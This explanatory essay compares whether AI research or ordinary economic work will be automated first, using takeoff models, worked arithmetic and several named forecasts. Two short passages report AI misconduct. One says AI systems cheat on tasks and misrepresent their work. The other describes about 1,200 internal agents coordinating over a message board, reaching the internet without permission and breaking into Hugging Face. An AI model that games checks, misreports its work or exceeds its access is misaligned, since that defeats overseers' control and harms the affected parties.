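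New training methods raise a similar problem. The reviewer argued that measures of algorithmic efficiency miss advances like chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Some methods of this kind help far more with mathematics and programming than with dealing with customers. The gap between the two curves can therefore change from one generation of AI to the next, which a fixed ratio between their thresholds can't represent.

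### Updating the model

The reviewer also asked for a test of the model, such as starting it in 2012 and comparing the results with the following ten years, or finding surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* partly does this by comparing the model's inputs with later measurements from Epoch AI. The computation used in training had been growing four- to fivefold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, both much faster than Davidson had expected.

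This is stronger evidence against Davidson's forecasts of investment and algorithmic progress than against the idea of separate curves. With the new growth rates and a lower estimate of the training needed, the same model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030 instead of around 2040.

The lower training estimate shows how easily the two curves can be confused. The update estimates that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI *research* tasks. It then uses that figure to calculate the effective compute needed to automate every task in the *economy*, which comes to about 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. If research tasks are ten times easier, the figure for the economy should be about ten times higher, or 2 × 10^33.

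At twelvefold growth a year, the correction delays full automation by less than a year, which is small next to the other uncertainties. The correction would be much larger if research were a thousand times easier, and no measurement yet rules that out. The update's 2.5 percent is an informed guess, based partly on tests in which AI systems matched researchers who had about four hours for a task. Estimating the gap between the curves would require a comparable figure for ordinary work, from the same AI systems at the same date.

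## A worked example of how the order changes what drives takeoff

Nobody has measured the gap between the two automation curves, but some arithmetic shows how much their order could matter. This example compares three versions of the same moment in takeoff. The largest training run uses the same effective compute in each, but the resulting AI can do different tasks. In the research-first case, AI can do 60 percent of the tasks in AI research and 20 percent of those in the wider economy. In the economy-first case, those shares are reversed. In the even case, AI can do 40 percent of the tasks in each.

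How long would effective compute then take to grow by another two orders of magnitude, half the distance Davidson puts between 20 percent and full automation?

### The three cases

By Davidson's rule, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) (the low gain) and at most 1/(1−x)^3 (the high gain). The high gain requires unlimited AI labour.

In Davidson's model, human effort alone improves software by 31 percent a year. This is a continuous rate, so it compounds to about 36 percent over a full year. The example multiplies it by the gain in research. It also lets the gain in GDP raise spending on chips once, in the same proportion, because Davidson assumes that spending on training runs rises with GDP. The time in years is then

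T = ln(100 / G) / (0.31 × R)

Here R is the gain in research, G is the gain in GDP, and ln is the natural logarithm. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes its first estimate of takeoff the same way, dividing the distance in effective compute by the speed of crossing it.

| | Research first | Even | Economy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research automated | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of wider economy automated | 20% | 40% | 60% |
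| Gain in research (low to high) | 2.5 to 15.6 | 1.67 to 4.6 | 1.25 to 1.95 |
| Gain in GDP (low to high) | 1.25 to 1.95 | 1.67 to 4.6 | 2.5 to 15.6 |
| Software growth per year, continuous | 78% to 484% | 52% to 144% | 39% to 61% |
| Improvement still needed from software | 80x to 51x | 60x to 22x | 40x to 6.4x |
| Years to a hundredfold increase | 5.7 to 0.8 | 7.9 to 2.1 | 9.5 to 3.1 |

In the research-first case with low gains, for example, higher GDP pays for 1.25 times as much computation, so software has to improve 80-fold to complete the hundredfold increase. At 78 percent a year, that takes 5.7 years. Without any automation, the hundredfold increase would take about 15 years.

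The case with the smallest gain in GDP is the fastest because, in this calculation, a gain in research speeds up every following year, while a gain in GDP counts only once. The research-first case hardly depends on the wider economy. If AI could do only 5 percent of economic tasks instead of 20, the low-gain time would be about three months longer.

A 25 percent gain in GDP would still be large by ordinary standards. At 3 percent growth a year, an economy takes seven or eight years to grow that much.

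### Harder ideas, slower factories

The calculation overstates software growth in the research-first case because it assumes that software keeps growing at the new, higher rate indefinitely. Davidson warns that the rule gives only the short-term boost to research, since faster research also reaches the harder problems sooner.

In Davidson's model, software efficiency depends on all the research done so far, and each doubling of that total brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If research suddenly runs 2.5 times as fast, the total grows 2.5 times as fast at first. But as the total gets larger, each year's work adds a smaller proportion to it. After four years, software growth has fallen from 78 percent a year to about 40 percent.

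In the long run, making research 2.5 times as fast gives a one-time 3.1-fold gain in software efficiency. That isn't much larger than the 2.5-fold gain in computation that the same degree of automation in the wider economy would pay for. The second table repeats the calculation with this correction, assuming that human research effort keeps growing at 25 percent a year.

| Years to a hundredfold increase | Research first | Even | Economy first |
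|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation, low gains | 5.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Simple calculation, high gains | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| With harder ideas, low gains | 10.5 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| With harder ideas, high gains | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| With harder ideas, high research gain, low GDP gain | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

When ideas are harder to find and both pools get the same type of gain, most of the research-first advantage disappears. The even case becomes the slowest because, under Davidson's rule, uneven automation produces a larger combined gain. For example, automating 60 percent of one pool and 20 percent of the other produces a larger gain than automating 40 percent of both.

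The calculation is too favorable to the economy-first case for a different reason. It assumes that GDP jumps as soon as AI can do the work, and that companies can turn the extra money into chips immediately. Davidson himself guesses that a shortage of equipment would limit the gain in GDP to about sixfold, which would rule out the 15.6-fold gain used here. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the limit at about fourfold.

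The high gain is more plausible in software research, which needs chips for experiments but no new factories. Davidson also expects developers to spend heavily on running AI researchers once they see what the researchers can do. The last row of the table therefore combines the high gain in research with the low gain in GDP. In that row, the research-first case takes about half as long as the economy-first case. This is probably the most realistic of the five rows, though it still assumes the economy-first case gets its extra chips without delay.

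The figures also assume that automation stays fixed while effective compute grows a hundredfold. If automation instead rises by another 20 percentage points in both pools after the first order of magnitude, roughly as Davidson's central estimates imply, the simple low-gain times fall by 25 to 30 percent, to 4.0 years for research first, 5.9 for the even case and 6.7 for economy first. Holding automation fixed therefore makes takeoff look slower but does little to favour either order.

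Other growth in computing power makes a bigger difference. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Software has also improved much faster than 31 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, ranging from threefold to tenfold a year.

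If chips grow 3.3-fold a year and software threefold before any help from AI, the simple low-gain times shrink to about 13 months for research first, 16 for the even case and 17 for economy first. The order may change the date by only a few months while investment continues at this pace, but it would matter more if the boom ended. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could restrict the supply of computing power. AI progress would then depend on better software, or on an economy productive enough to pay for more chips.

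### Software-driven and growth-driven takeoff

The order affects what drives takeoff more reliably than how long it lasts. In a software-driven takeoff, most of the additional effective compute comes from better algorithms running on much the same chips. AI research accelerates while most other work continues as before. In a growth-driven takeoff, much more of the additional effective compute comes from more chips. AI first does a large share of ordinary work, output rises, and some of the extra income pays for chip factories, power stations and further research.

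Even in the economy-first case, software has to supply a 40-fold improvement if the gains are low, because the example lets GDP rise only once. In a real growth-driven takeoff, higher output would pay for more machines and chips, which would raise output again.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast this cycle could run with no new technology. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and could also operate robots. The estimate uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these tables, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

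Such an economy could grow this fast mainly because it could reinvest far more of its output. The United States now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories are of little use today without more people to staff them, but an automated economy could also build automated workers.

At one doubling a year, output would take almost seven years to grow a hundredfold. But Binder expects the first doubling to take several years, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and not enough of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

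These figures are closer to an upper limit for growth-driven takeoff than to a forecast for the economy-first case. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is the same arithmetic as Davidson's low gain. By that arithmetic, production could grow only 2.5-fold if people still had to do 40 percent of the tasks. Further growth would need AI that can take over more tasks, and in the economy-first case, AI is not yet doing much of the research that would produce it.

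Cunningham and colleagues focus on the software feedback loop in their estimates, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. That expectation does not settle whether the software loop can sustain itself.

The two kinds of takeoff would also look different to people outside AI companies. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast its effects on the world grow. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, which calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. An economy-first takeoff could easily meet this definition, because ordinary work changes early. A research-first takeoff might not, since AI's abilities could grow enormously before output doubled once.

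### When the lagging curve catches up

If each order of magnitude adds 20 percentage points, the hundredfold increase lets AI in the research-first case automate 100 percent of AI research and 60 percent of the wider economy. Research no longer has to wait for people, so AI could improve quickly enough to gain the remaining economic skills soon afterwards, especially if experiments don't become the new bottleneck.

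Output couldn't rise as fast, because companies would still have to reorganise their work and build the chips, robots and factories to use these skills. GDP might therefore change little for several years before climbing steeply, and by then AI would already be much better than people at research.

Even a small amount of automation in the wider economy may affect takeoff. Davidson and colleagues simulated fully automated software research with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. The calculation is simple and leaves out bottlenecks, so it's a poor guide to dates. But it shows how a little economic automation can add to a software-driven takeoff by financing more research and chips.

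Davidson and colleagues explain that, in this model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of goods and services. A research-first takeoff that included chip design would therefore get more computing power per dollar, even if the wider economy had little extra to spend.

The economy's curve could also stop rising. Cunningham and colleagues describe how better algorithms might add less and less to AI's broad abilities, for example because developers lack data on ordinary work. In that case, software progress alone would not close the gap, and developers would have to collect the missing data.

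In the economy-first case, the hundredfold increase lets AI do 100 percent of the wider economy's cognitive tasks and 60 percent of AI research. AI then automates the last research tasks in a much richer world with far more chips. Developers could use those chips to run AI researchers as soon as people were no longer the bottleneck, so software progress might speed up late but very suddenly. Governments and companies would have gained more experience with capable AI during the years of rising output, but that output would also have paid for the computing power behind the acceleration.

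Davidson's 10,000 simulations give some idea of how the two drivers combine when research is somewhat easier to automate. Ten years before full automation of the economy, software efficiency typically doubles every 2.9 years and world output every 21 years. Five years before, the doubling times are 2.4 and 8.4 years. Two years before, they are 1.2 and 2.4 years, and one year before, they are about two months and eight months. Output growth starts far behind software's and speeds up sharply near the end. Davidson thinks these output growth rates are too high because the simulations have no deployment lags, so output growth in a real economy would probably stay further behind.

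## The case that AI research is automated first

In the research-first case of the worked example, AI could do 60 percent of AI research but only 20 percent of other work. People who expect a gap like this usually begin by looking at how AI researchers spend their time.

### What AI researchers do

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes interviews with eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked or had recently worked at large AI companies. They repeatedly form a hypothesis, build an experiment to test it, run the experiment and interpret the result. If the result is surprising, they may suspect a bug and use smaller hypotheses and experiments to track it down. The table shows how easily they thought AI could take over each part of this work.

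| Kind of work | Example | Ease of automation |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Detailed planning | Turning an idea into a list of experiments | Unclear |
| Building prototypes | Writing the code for an experiment | Easier |
| Improving performance | Making a system run at large scale | Unclear |
| Debugging | Finding and fixing the cause of an error | Easier |
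| Organising large training runs | Dividing chips between jobs | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Noticing that part of a cluster has failed | Easier |
| Analysing results | Deciding whether the results support the idea | Harder |

All eight said that engineering and debugging can take a lot of time. Six stressed that planning is important because a badly chosen topic spoils everything that follows, but their descriptions suggest that planning takes little time. One said that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60 percent of their time. Another thought the same AI would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

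Automating 60 percent of the work would make a researcher 2.5 times as productive under the low-gain rule from the worked example. Going much further would require AI that helps with the work in the rows marked "harder".

These are rough impressions, and nobody timed the interviewees at work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O\*NET is a US government database of about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to an AI researcher has tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI rated each task on its own list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

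Averaging the ratings wouldn't give the share of research that AI has automated, because an hour spent choosing a direction can matter more than a week of debugging. The list could also make full automation look further away than it is. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write summary memos, for example, if they can communicate with one another in other ways.

In 2024, only two of Owen's interviewees predicted that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that research staff at leading companies were delegating core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some were delegating all their coding. The two interviewees were right about the engineering, which took about two years. Most of the remaining disagreement is about planning and analysis.

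### Work that AI can practise

Software research happens on computers, so an AI agent with access to a company's code and chips can take every action a researcher can. This is the first reason Chan and colleagues give for thinking that AI research "may well be automated before most other work".

AI research happens mostly on computers, which distinguishes it from plumbing and surgery but hardly from accounting or translation. By itself, this would suggest that AI will automate AI research and office work at about the same time. It is also less true of hardware research.

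A stronger reason is that computers can check many of the results, as they can in mathematics. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. An agent can test whether a change to a training program makes it faster, and it can test many changes in a day. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

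Automatic checks work less well for deciding what to research. The value of a research direction may become clear only months later, after someone has tried it in a large training run. One interviewee told Owen that some new training methods had never worked on small models but worked on large ones. An AI that had practised on small experiments would learn to reject those methods.

Even debugging doesn't always have a reliable check. Another interviewee said the hardest bugs produce wrong results without raising an error message. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Reinforcement learning will teach a model to cheat if cheating lets it pass the check.

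Some early evidence suggests that AI can also learn to judge experiments. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group used tasks with answers it could verify, where AI should do best. The result weakens the claim that research taste is out of reach for AI, but it's a poor guide to how well AI would do on questions that take months to answer.

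The third advantage is training material. Besides public code, an AI company has records of its own code changes, experiments and results. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. That should increase the advantage of kinds of work for which AI can generate its own practice data.

But a lot of what researchers know never gets written down. One of Owen's interviewees spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters that no research paper would mention. Another had to work out how a chip was designed before writing faster code for it. A company's internal records probably cover the cluster work better than the chip work, because they show what an engineer typed but not always why. If the missing reasoning is what separates good researchers from average ones, plentiful data will help AI much more with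 engineering than with research.

### Companies that automate their own work

An AI company that wants to automate AI research already employs experts in that work. They notice a tool's mistakes the same day and know how to train the next version to avoid them. To automate accounting, the company has to find out what accountants do and hire people who can tell good work from bad.

Knowing the job may not be enough to automate it if part of the job is understanding every detail. An interviewee told Owen that good research requires writing the code for something new yourself and keeping track of each decision along the way. A team that hands its coding to AI could therefore get worse at interpreting its results. This would slow progress most in the middle of the automation curve, when AI writes the code but people still interpret the results.

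The deployment lag should also be short, as Davidson expected, because a company can use a new system in its own research before selling it to anyone. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing, since most current reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or don't specify what companies should report.

Governments could remove this advantage. Chan and colleagues want them to consider requiring outside tests of AI systems before internal use, placing auditors inside companies, and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Companies may also limit their internal use of AI to protect themselves. The paper describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents separate security tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into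 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer has good reason to restrict agents that might behave like this, and the restrictions would also apply to agents doing research.

The last reason is that an hour of a researcher's time is worth more to an AI company than most of the work its customers do with AI, because faster research can put the company ahead of its rivals. Replacing that hour would also take little of the company's computing capacity. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word), and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. Matching 5,000 researchers would therefore take 2.5 billion tokens a day, or 0.025 percent of that capacity. If research took ten times as many tokens, the share would be 0.25 percent.

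At that price, a company can automate its research without taking chips away from paying customers. It could even use AI that costs far more per hour than an accounting firm would pay. Experiments, however, can use as many chips as the company has. Three of Owen's interviewees suggested that a shortage of computing power could delay automation even after AI had the skills, and that companies might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models. If researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, saving an hour of their time is worth much less.

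The arguments based on companies' incentives are probably stronger than those based on what AI can learn. Given these incentives, companies will likely try to automate AI research early and use whatever works, but the hardest research tasks may not be easier to automate than ordinary jobs.

### From automated research to an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues care about the order of automation because they think automated research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. They argue that once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

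Chan and colleagues base their forecast for the skills themselves on measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR records how long human experts need for the tasks that AI can complete. That time has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continued, AI could complete research projects that take human experts several months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative.

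They name four things that could prevent an explosion: new ideas getting harder to find, shortages of chips and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs. To get around slow training runs, they suggest that companies could keep improving a model they have already trained instead of starting again. For tasks that resist automation, they rely on theoretical work in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottleneck, but they admit that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

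These obstacles affect the order of automation differently. A three-month training run limits how fast AI progresses, but it doesn't protect anyone's job, because an AI can wait for the result as well as a person can. Scarce chips don't make people much more useful either. AI research could therefore be automated first without speeding up very much. Tasks that resist automation are the main threat to the research-first view, because people would still have to do them.

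Chan and colleagues also give reasons to expect the rest of the economy to lag. They think even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. But they don't compare AI research with other occupations task by task. Their evidence that AI is getting better at research is much stronger than their evidence that it will fully automate research before it can do most office jobs.

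### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The best-known account of a research-first takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by members of the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI goes from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months in 2027. It then automates most of the economy by about 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so research leads the rest of the economy by roughly two years.

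The forecast behind the scenario divided takeoff into milestones. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and how much AI would speed up that work. If people would need ten years and AI made research 20 times as fast, the step would take six months. This example holds the speedup constant, but in the forecast it grew during each step. The forecasters assumed that the company got no additional chips, so income from the wider economy could not affect the forecast.

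The group replaced this forecast, and a companion model of when superhuman coders would arrive, with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With central values for every input, the predicted arrival of superhuman coders moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. Like the simple calculation in the worked example, the older model ignored that ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated the speedup from partly automated research.

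The forecasters say these corrections changed their forecast more than new evidence about AI did. A research-first forecast can therefore move by years without any new evidence about how good AI is at research.

The new model has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI gains research taste, until it matches the best human researcher and can do all of the company's software research. In the third, AI improves itself, sometimes reaching superintelligence within months and sometimes stalling until it gets more chips.

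The length of the second stage depends partly on how good AI's research taste already is when coding is fully automated. If AI is still a poor judge of experiments, faster coding soon stops helping, because the company doesn't have enough chips to run everything its coders can build. In the third stage, research taste matters more than coding. In 38 percent of simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of the research speedup come sooner than the last.

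The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. It estimates AI's general abilities by a very rough conversion from its abilities at AI research. It can't test whether AI research is automated first because it has no separate curve for anything else.

To account for some of what the model leaves out, Eli Lifland used his judgement to raise its estimate from 43 percent to 60 percent for the chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of an automated coder. He did so mainly because the model omits hardware and economic automation, and because AI might choose research that needs fewer chips. Even people who expect AI research to be automated first think the economic route could determine how long takeoff lasts if the software route stalls.

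### Revisions in 2026

Three months after the new model appeared, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A revision in the summer of 2026 changed the dates only slightly but added two new ways to estimate them.

One forecast of when coding will be automated starts from how much AI already speeds it up. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The forecast depends on the current speedup and its growth rate, both of which are hard to measure.

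The other method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. It treats sales to the wider economy as a sign of AI's capability, but the model doesn't include companies using higher revenue to buy more chips. The AI Futures Project found that both methods gave dates close to those from METR's task lengths. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

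The revision also added the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower. The group estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. The forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any delay from governments. Because the model leaves out hardware automation, Brendan Halstead, a third author, adjusted for it by capping takeoff at two, five or ten years in most simulations.

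A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forum version of the same revision, noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at almost everything was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. If two people who built the same model can watch the same events for years without their forecasts converging, much of the forecast must come from inputs that nobody has measured.

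### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa built a simpler model partly because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, one of which can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049 by itself. Kwa's version, published in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight. It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

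f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and computing power contribute to research, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder.

The second equation is the automation curve. C × S is effective compute, and E is the amount at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The curve is S-shaped, rising fastest in the middle and then approaching 100 percent without reaching it. The number v sets its steepness. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute with the steepest curve in Kwa's range, about 500,000 times as much in the middle of the range, and over 200 million times as much with the flattest curve.

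Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives 13-fold annual growth in effective compute. If that rate stayed constant, going from 50 to 99 percent automation would take 2.7 years on the steepest curve, about five years on the middle one and 7.5 years on the flattest. The full model's median date for 99 percent automation is late 2032, though the note elsewhere gives mid-2032.

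Several of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious. In the model, automated tasks can't make up for unautomated ones, so people limit the speed of research until the end, and research taste never becomes a separate source of acceleration. Even so, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model of this kind will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

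The dates are less reliable than that conclusion. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work, and most inputs are educated guesses. Testing the model on earlier years probably wouldn't help, because AI was doing very little AI research before 2025.

Kwa acknowledges that the model has no feedback from the wider economy, unlike Epoch AI's GATE. The model's equations show that this omission could matter a lot. When AI does 99 percent of the tasks, people concentrate on the last 1 percent, which has the same effect as having a hundred times as many researchers. But α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so this multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5. Three years of growth in computing power at 2.6-fold a year multiplies research output by 4 to 12.

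Most of the early acceleration in this research-only model therefore comes from a growing supply of chips, which is built in as an assumption even though somebody has to pay for them. If computing power stopped growing while software efficiency still rose fivefold a year, going from 50 to 99 percent automation would take about eight years instead of five in the middle of Kwa's range. It would probably take even longer, because software research also needs chips. AI companies could buy chips with investors' money for a while, but eventually they would need revenue from customers whose work AI had made more productive.

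## The case that the wider economy is automated first

In Kwa's model, someone has to keep paying for more chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect the money to come from AI that does ordinary work. They argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, March 2025) that AI will improve mainly because companies build more computing infrastructure. They expect it to take over ordinary jobs in waves, over several years or even decades, and most people to notice these waves well before AI brings explosive growth or big gains in human lifespan. They call this a "general automation explosion".

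The essay claims that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work rather than research, and that AI will do a large share of ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers. The first claim could be true even if the second were false. For example, an AI that mastered research in 2028 and all other work in 2030 might still produce most of its economic value outside research.

### What research contributes to growth

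Erdil and Barnett accept that AI used only for research would be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they deny that research would be its most valuable use. Their main evidence is a breakdown of growth in US labour productivity (output per hour of work) between 1988 and 2022. The table uses their figures, and its last row is the remainder.

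| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Private research | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public research | 0.2 | 10% |
| Better management, learning on the job, spread of know-how and similar gains | 0.4 | 20% |
| More capital per worker | about 0.9 | 50% |
| Remainder, mainly workers' education and experience | about 0.2 | 10% |
| Total | 1.9 | 100% |

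The first three rows make up total factor productivity, the growth that economists can't attribute to more capital or better-qualified workers. Research accounts for half of this growth, but only about a fifth of all growth in output per hour. Its share of GDP growth is smaller still, because GDP also rises when more people work.

The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion, or a little over 3 percent of GDP, on private research. This five-to-one ratio matches their relative contributions to growth.

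But growth accounting probably understates research's contribution to growth. When a factory replaces its machines with better ones, economists attribute much of the gain to capital, even if the factory bought the machines only because research had improved them. Erdil and Barnett allow for something like this with a higher estimate, based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which assumes that research causes *all* growth in total factor productivity. On that assumption, 1 percent more research spending eventually raises output by about 0.3 percent, compared with about 0.12 percent on Erdil and Barnett's own figures. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent.

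On either estimate, a 1 percent increase in labour adds more output than a 1 percent increase in research, but it also costs far more. US workers earn about $18 trillion a year, according to a figure Fortune quotes from Mechanize, a start-up that Erdil and Barnett later helped to found. One percent more labour would therefore cost about $180 billion and add about the same amount of output in an economy of about $30 trillion. One percent more research would cost $10 billion and eventually add about $36 billion a year, or $90 billion on the generous estimate.

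So while AI workers are scarce, society would gain more from putting them into research, provided it could wait some years for the results. Once they are plentiful, most of the gain would come from ordinary work, because there is so much more of it. Erdil and Barnett's figures support the claim that ordinary work offers more value, but they support it better for takeoff as a whole than for the beginning.

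Most of the benefit of research goes to competitors and customers rather than to the company paying for it, and Erdil and Barnett argue that this weakens the incentive to use AI for research. They advise AI companies to concentrate on agents that can browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office tasks.

### Why AI research may be a special case

The national figures mostly cover research on products such as drugs, cars and aircraft. An AI company that finds a better training method can keep it secret and use it in its next model, so it captures a larger share of the benefit than the average in those figures. Unlike a better car engine, the method also improves the AI systems that do the company's research.

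Erdil and Barnett think this software feedback loop would have about an even chance of sustaining itself if research depended only on researchers' effort. But they think research also needs experiments, and that more thinking can't fully make up for a shortage of chips to run them on.

One argument uses an estimate from American manufacturing, where economists have put the substitutability of labour and capital at 0.7. Below 1, adding more of one input can't keep making up for a shortage of the other. If the same figure applied to AI research, and researchers and experiments mattered equally at the start, even unlimited AI researchers could raise research input only about fivefold without more chips.

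Factory data are a questionable source for this number, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research. They also point out that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment have not sharply accelerated science. Strong bottlenecks could explain this, but so could the tools having automated only a small part of the work. Under Davidson's low-gain rule, automating a fifth of research makes it only 1.25 times as productive.

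Erdil and Barnett think AI would have to spread through the whole semiconductor supply chain, and probably beyond it, to relieve a shortage of chips. That is more convincing for building chip factories than for designing chips, which they say little about automating in the essay.

A company might also automate research first *because* ordinary work is so valuable. Teaching AI to do AI research could make bookkeeping and thousands of other jobs cheaper to automate, whereas teaching it bookkeeping gives the company only one new product. Governments may also start with research, because an advantage in chips, hacking or weapons could matter more to them than a larger GDP. Even if governments did start there, most of AI's economic value could still come from ordinary work later.

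### The skills argument

The case for this order starts with the tasks researchers do. Erdil and Barnett judged that six of the 14 tasks the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists need only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The task at the top of the list is following safety procedures around toxic materials. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it labeled many as needing physical presence or complex computer use.

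To replace a researcher completely, AI would have to operate ordinary software, work with a team, keep a long project on course and, in many fields, handle laboratory equipment. An AI with all these skills could also do many routine jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to have replaced a large part of the general workforce by the time it can fully replace researchers.

Medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers because their work includes physical tasks, such as preparing tissue samples, that AI research doesn't require. The argument is weaker without those tasks but still serious, because an AI that can run a six-month software project with several colleagues can presumably also learn simpler work such as processing invoices.

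The argument assumes that a researcher's skills include those of most routine jobs. The essay's examples of people in common jobs are retail workers, real estate agents and IT professionals. But a software researcher doesn't restock shelves or show houses, so AI could replace the researcher without being able to do all of a retail worker's or real estate agent's job.

Routine work can also demand more reliability than research. A company can test twenty changes that an AI suggests to a training program and keep the only one that works, but a payroll department can't use an AI that gets even one payslip in twenty wrong, unless somebody checks them all. Being slightly cleverer may also make a researcher far more productive, but probably not a receptionist. AI that is brilliant but erratic would therefore suit research better than many jobs that people need less training to do.

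Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about skills, their prediction is compatible with a research-first takeoff, because it compares a *large share* of ordinary work with *all* of research. Suppose AI could do 90 percent of AI research and 30 percent of other work in 2028, then all of AI research and 80 percent of other work in 2032. AI would have taken over most ordinary work before it fully replaced researchers, as they predict. But by the low-gain rule, research would already have been ten times as productive in 2028, when people still did most other work.

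Delays in deployment make it harder for the wider economy to be automated first. Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will displace workers on a large scale, which requires employers to use it. Suppose AI companies need six months to put a new skill to work and other employers need four years. For ordinary jobs to be automated first, AI would have to gain the skills for them more than three and a half years before it gained those for research. Erdil and Barnett's essay gives reasons to think the skills for ordinary jobs will come first, but no estimate of how much earlier.

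If the job losses come early enough, people will get plenty of warning. Erdil and Barnett expect them to change public opinion about AI long before growth becomes explosive, and think it's a mistake to plan as if voters' attitudes toward AI won't change. A takeoff with this much warning would probably count as slow by Christiano's GDP-doubling test.

### GATE, a model of the economic route

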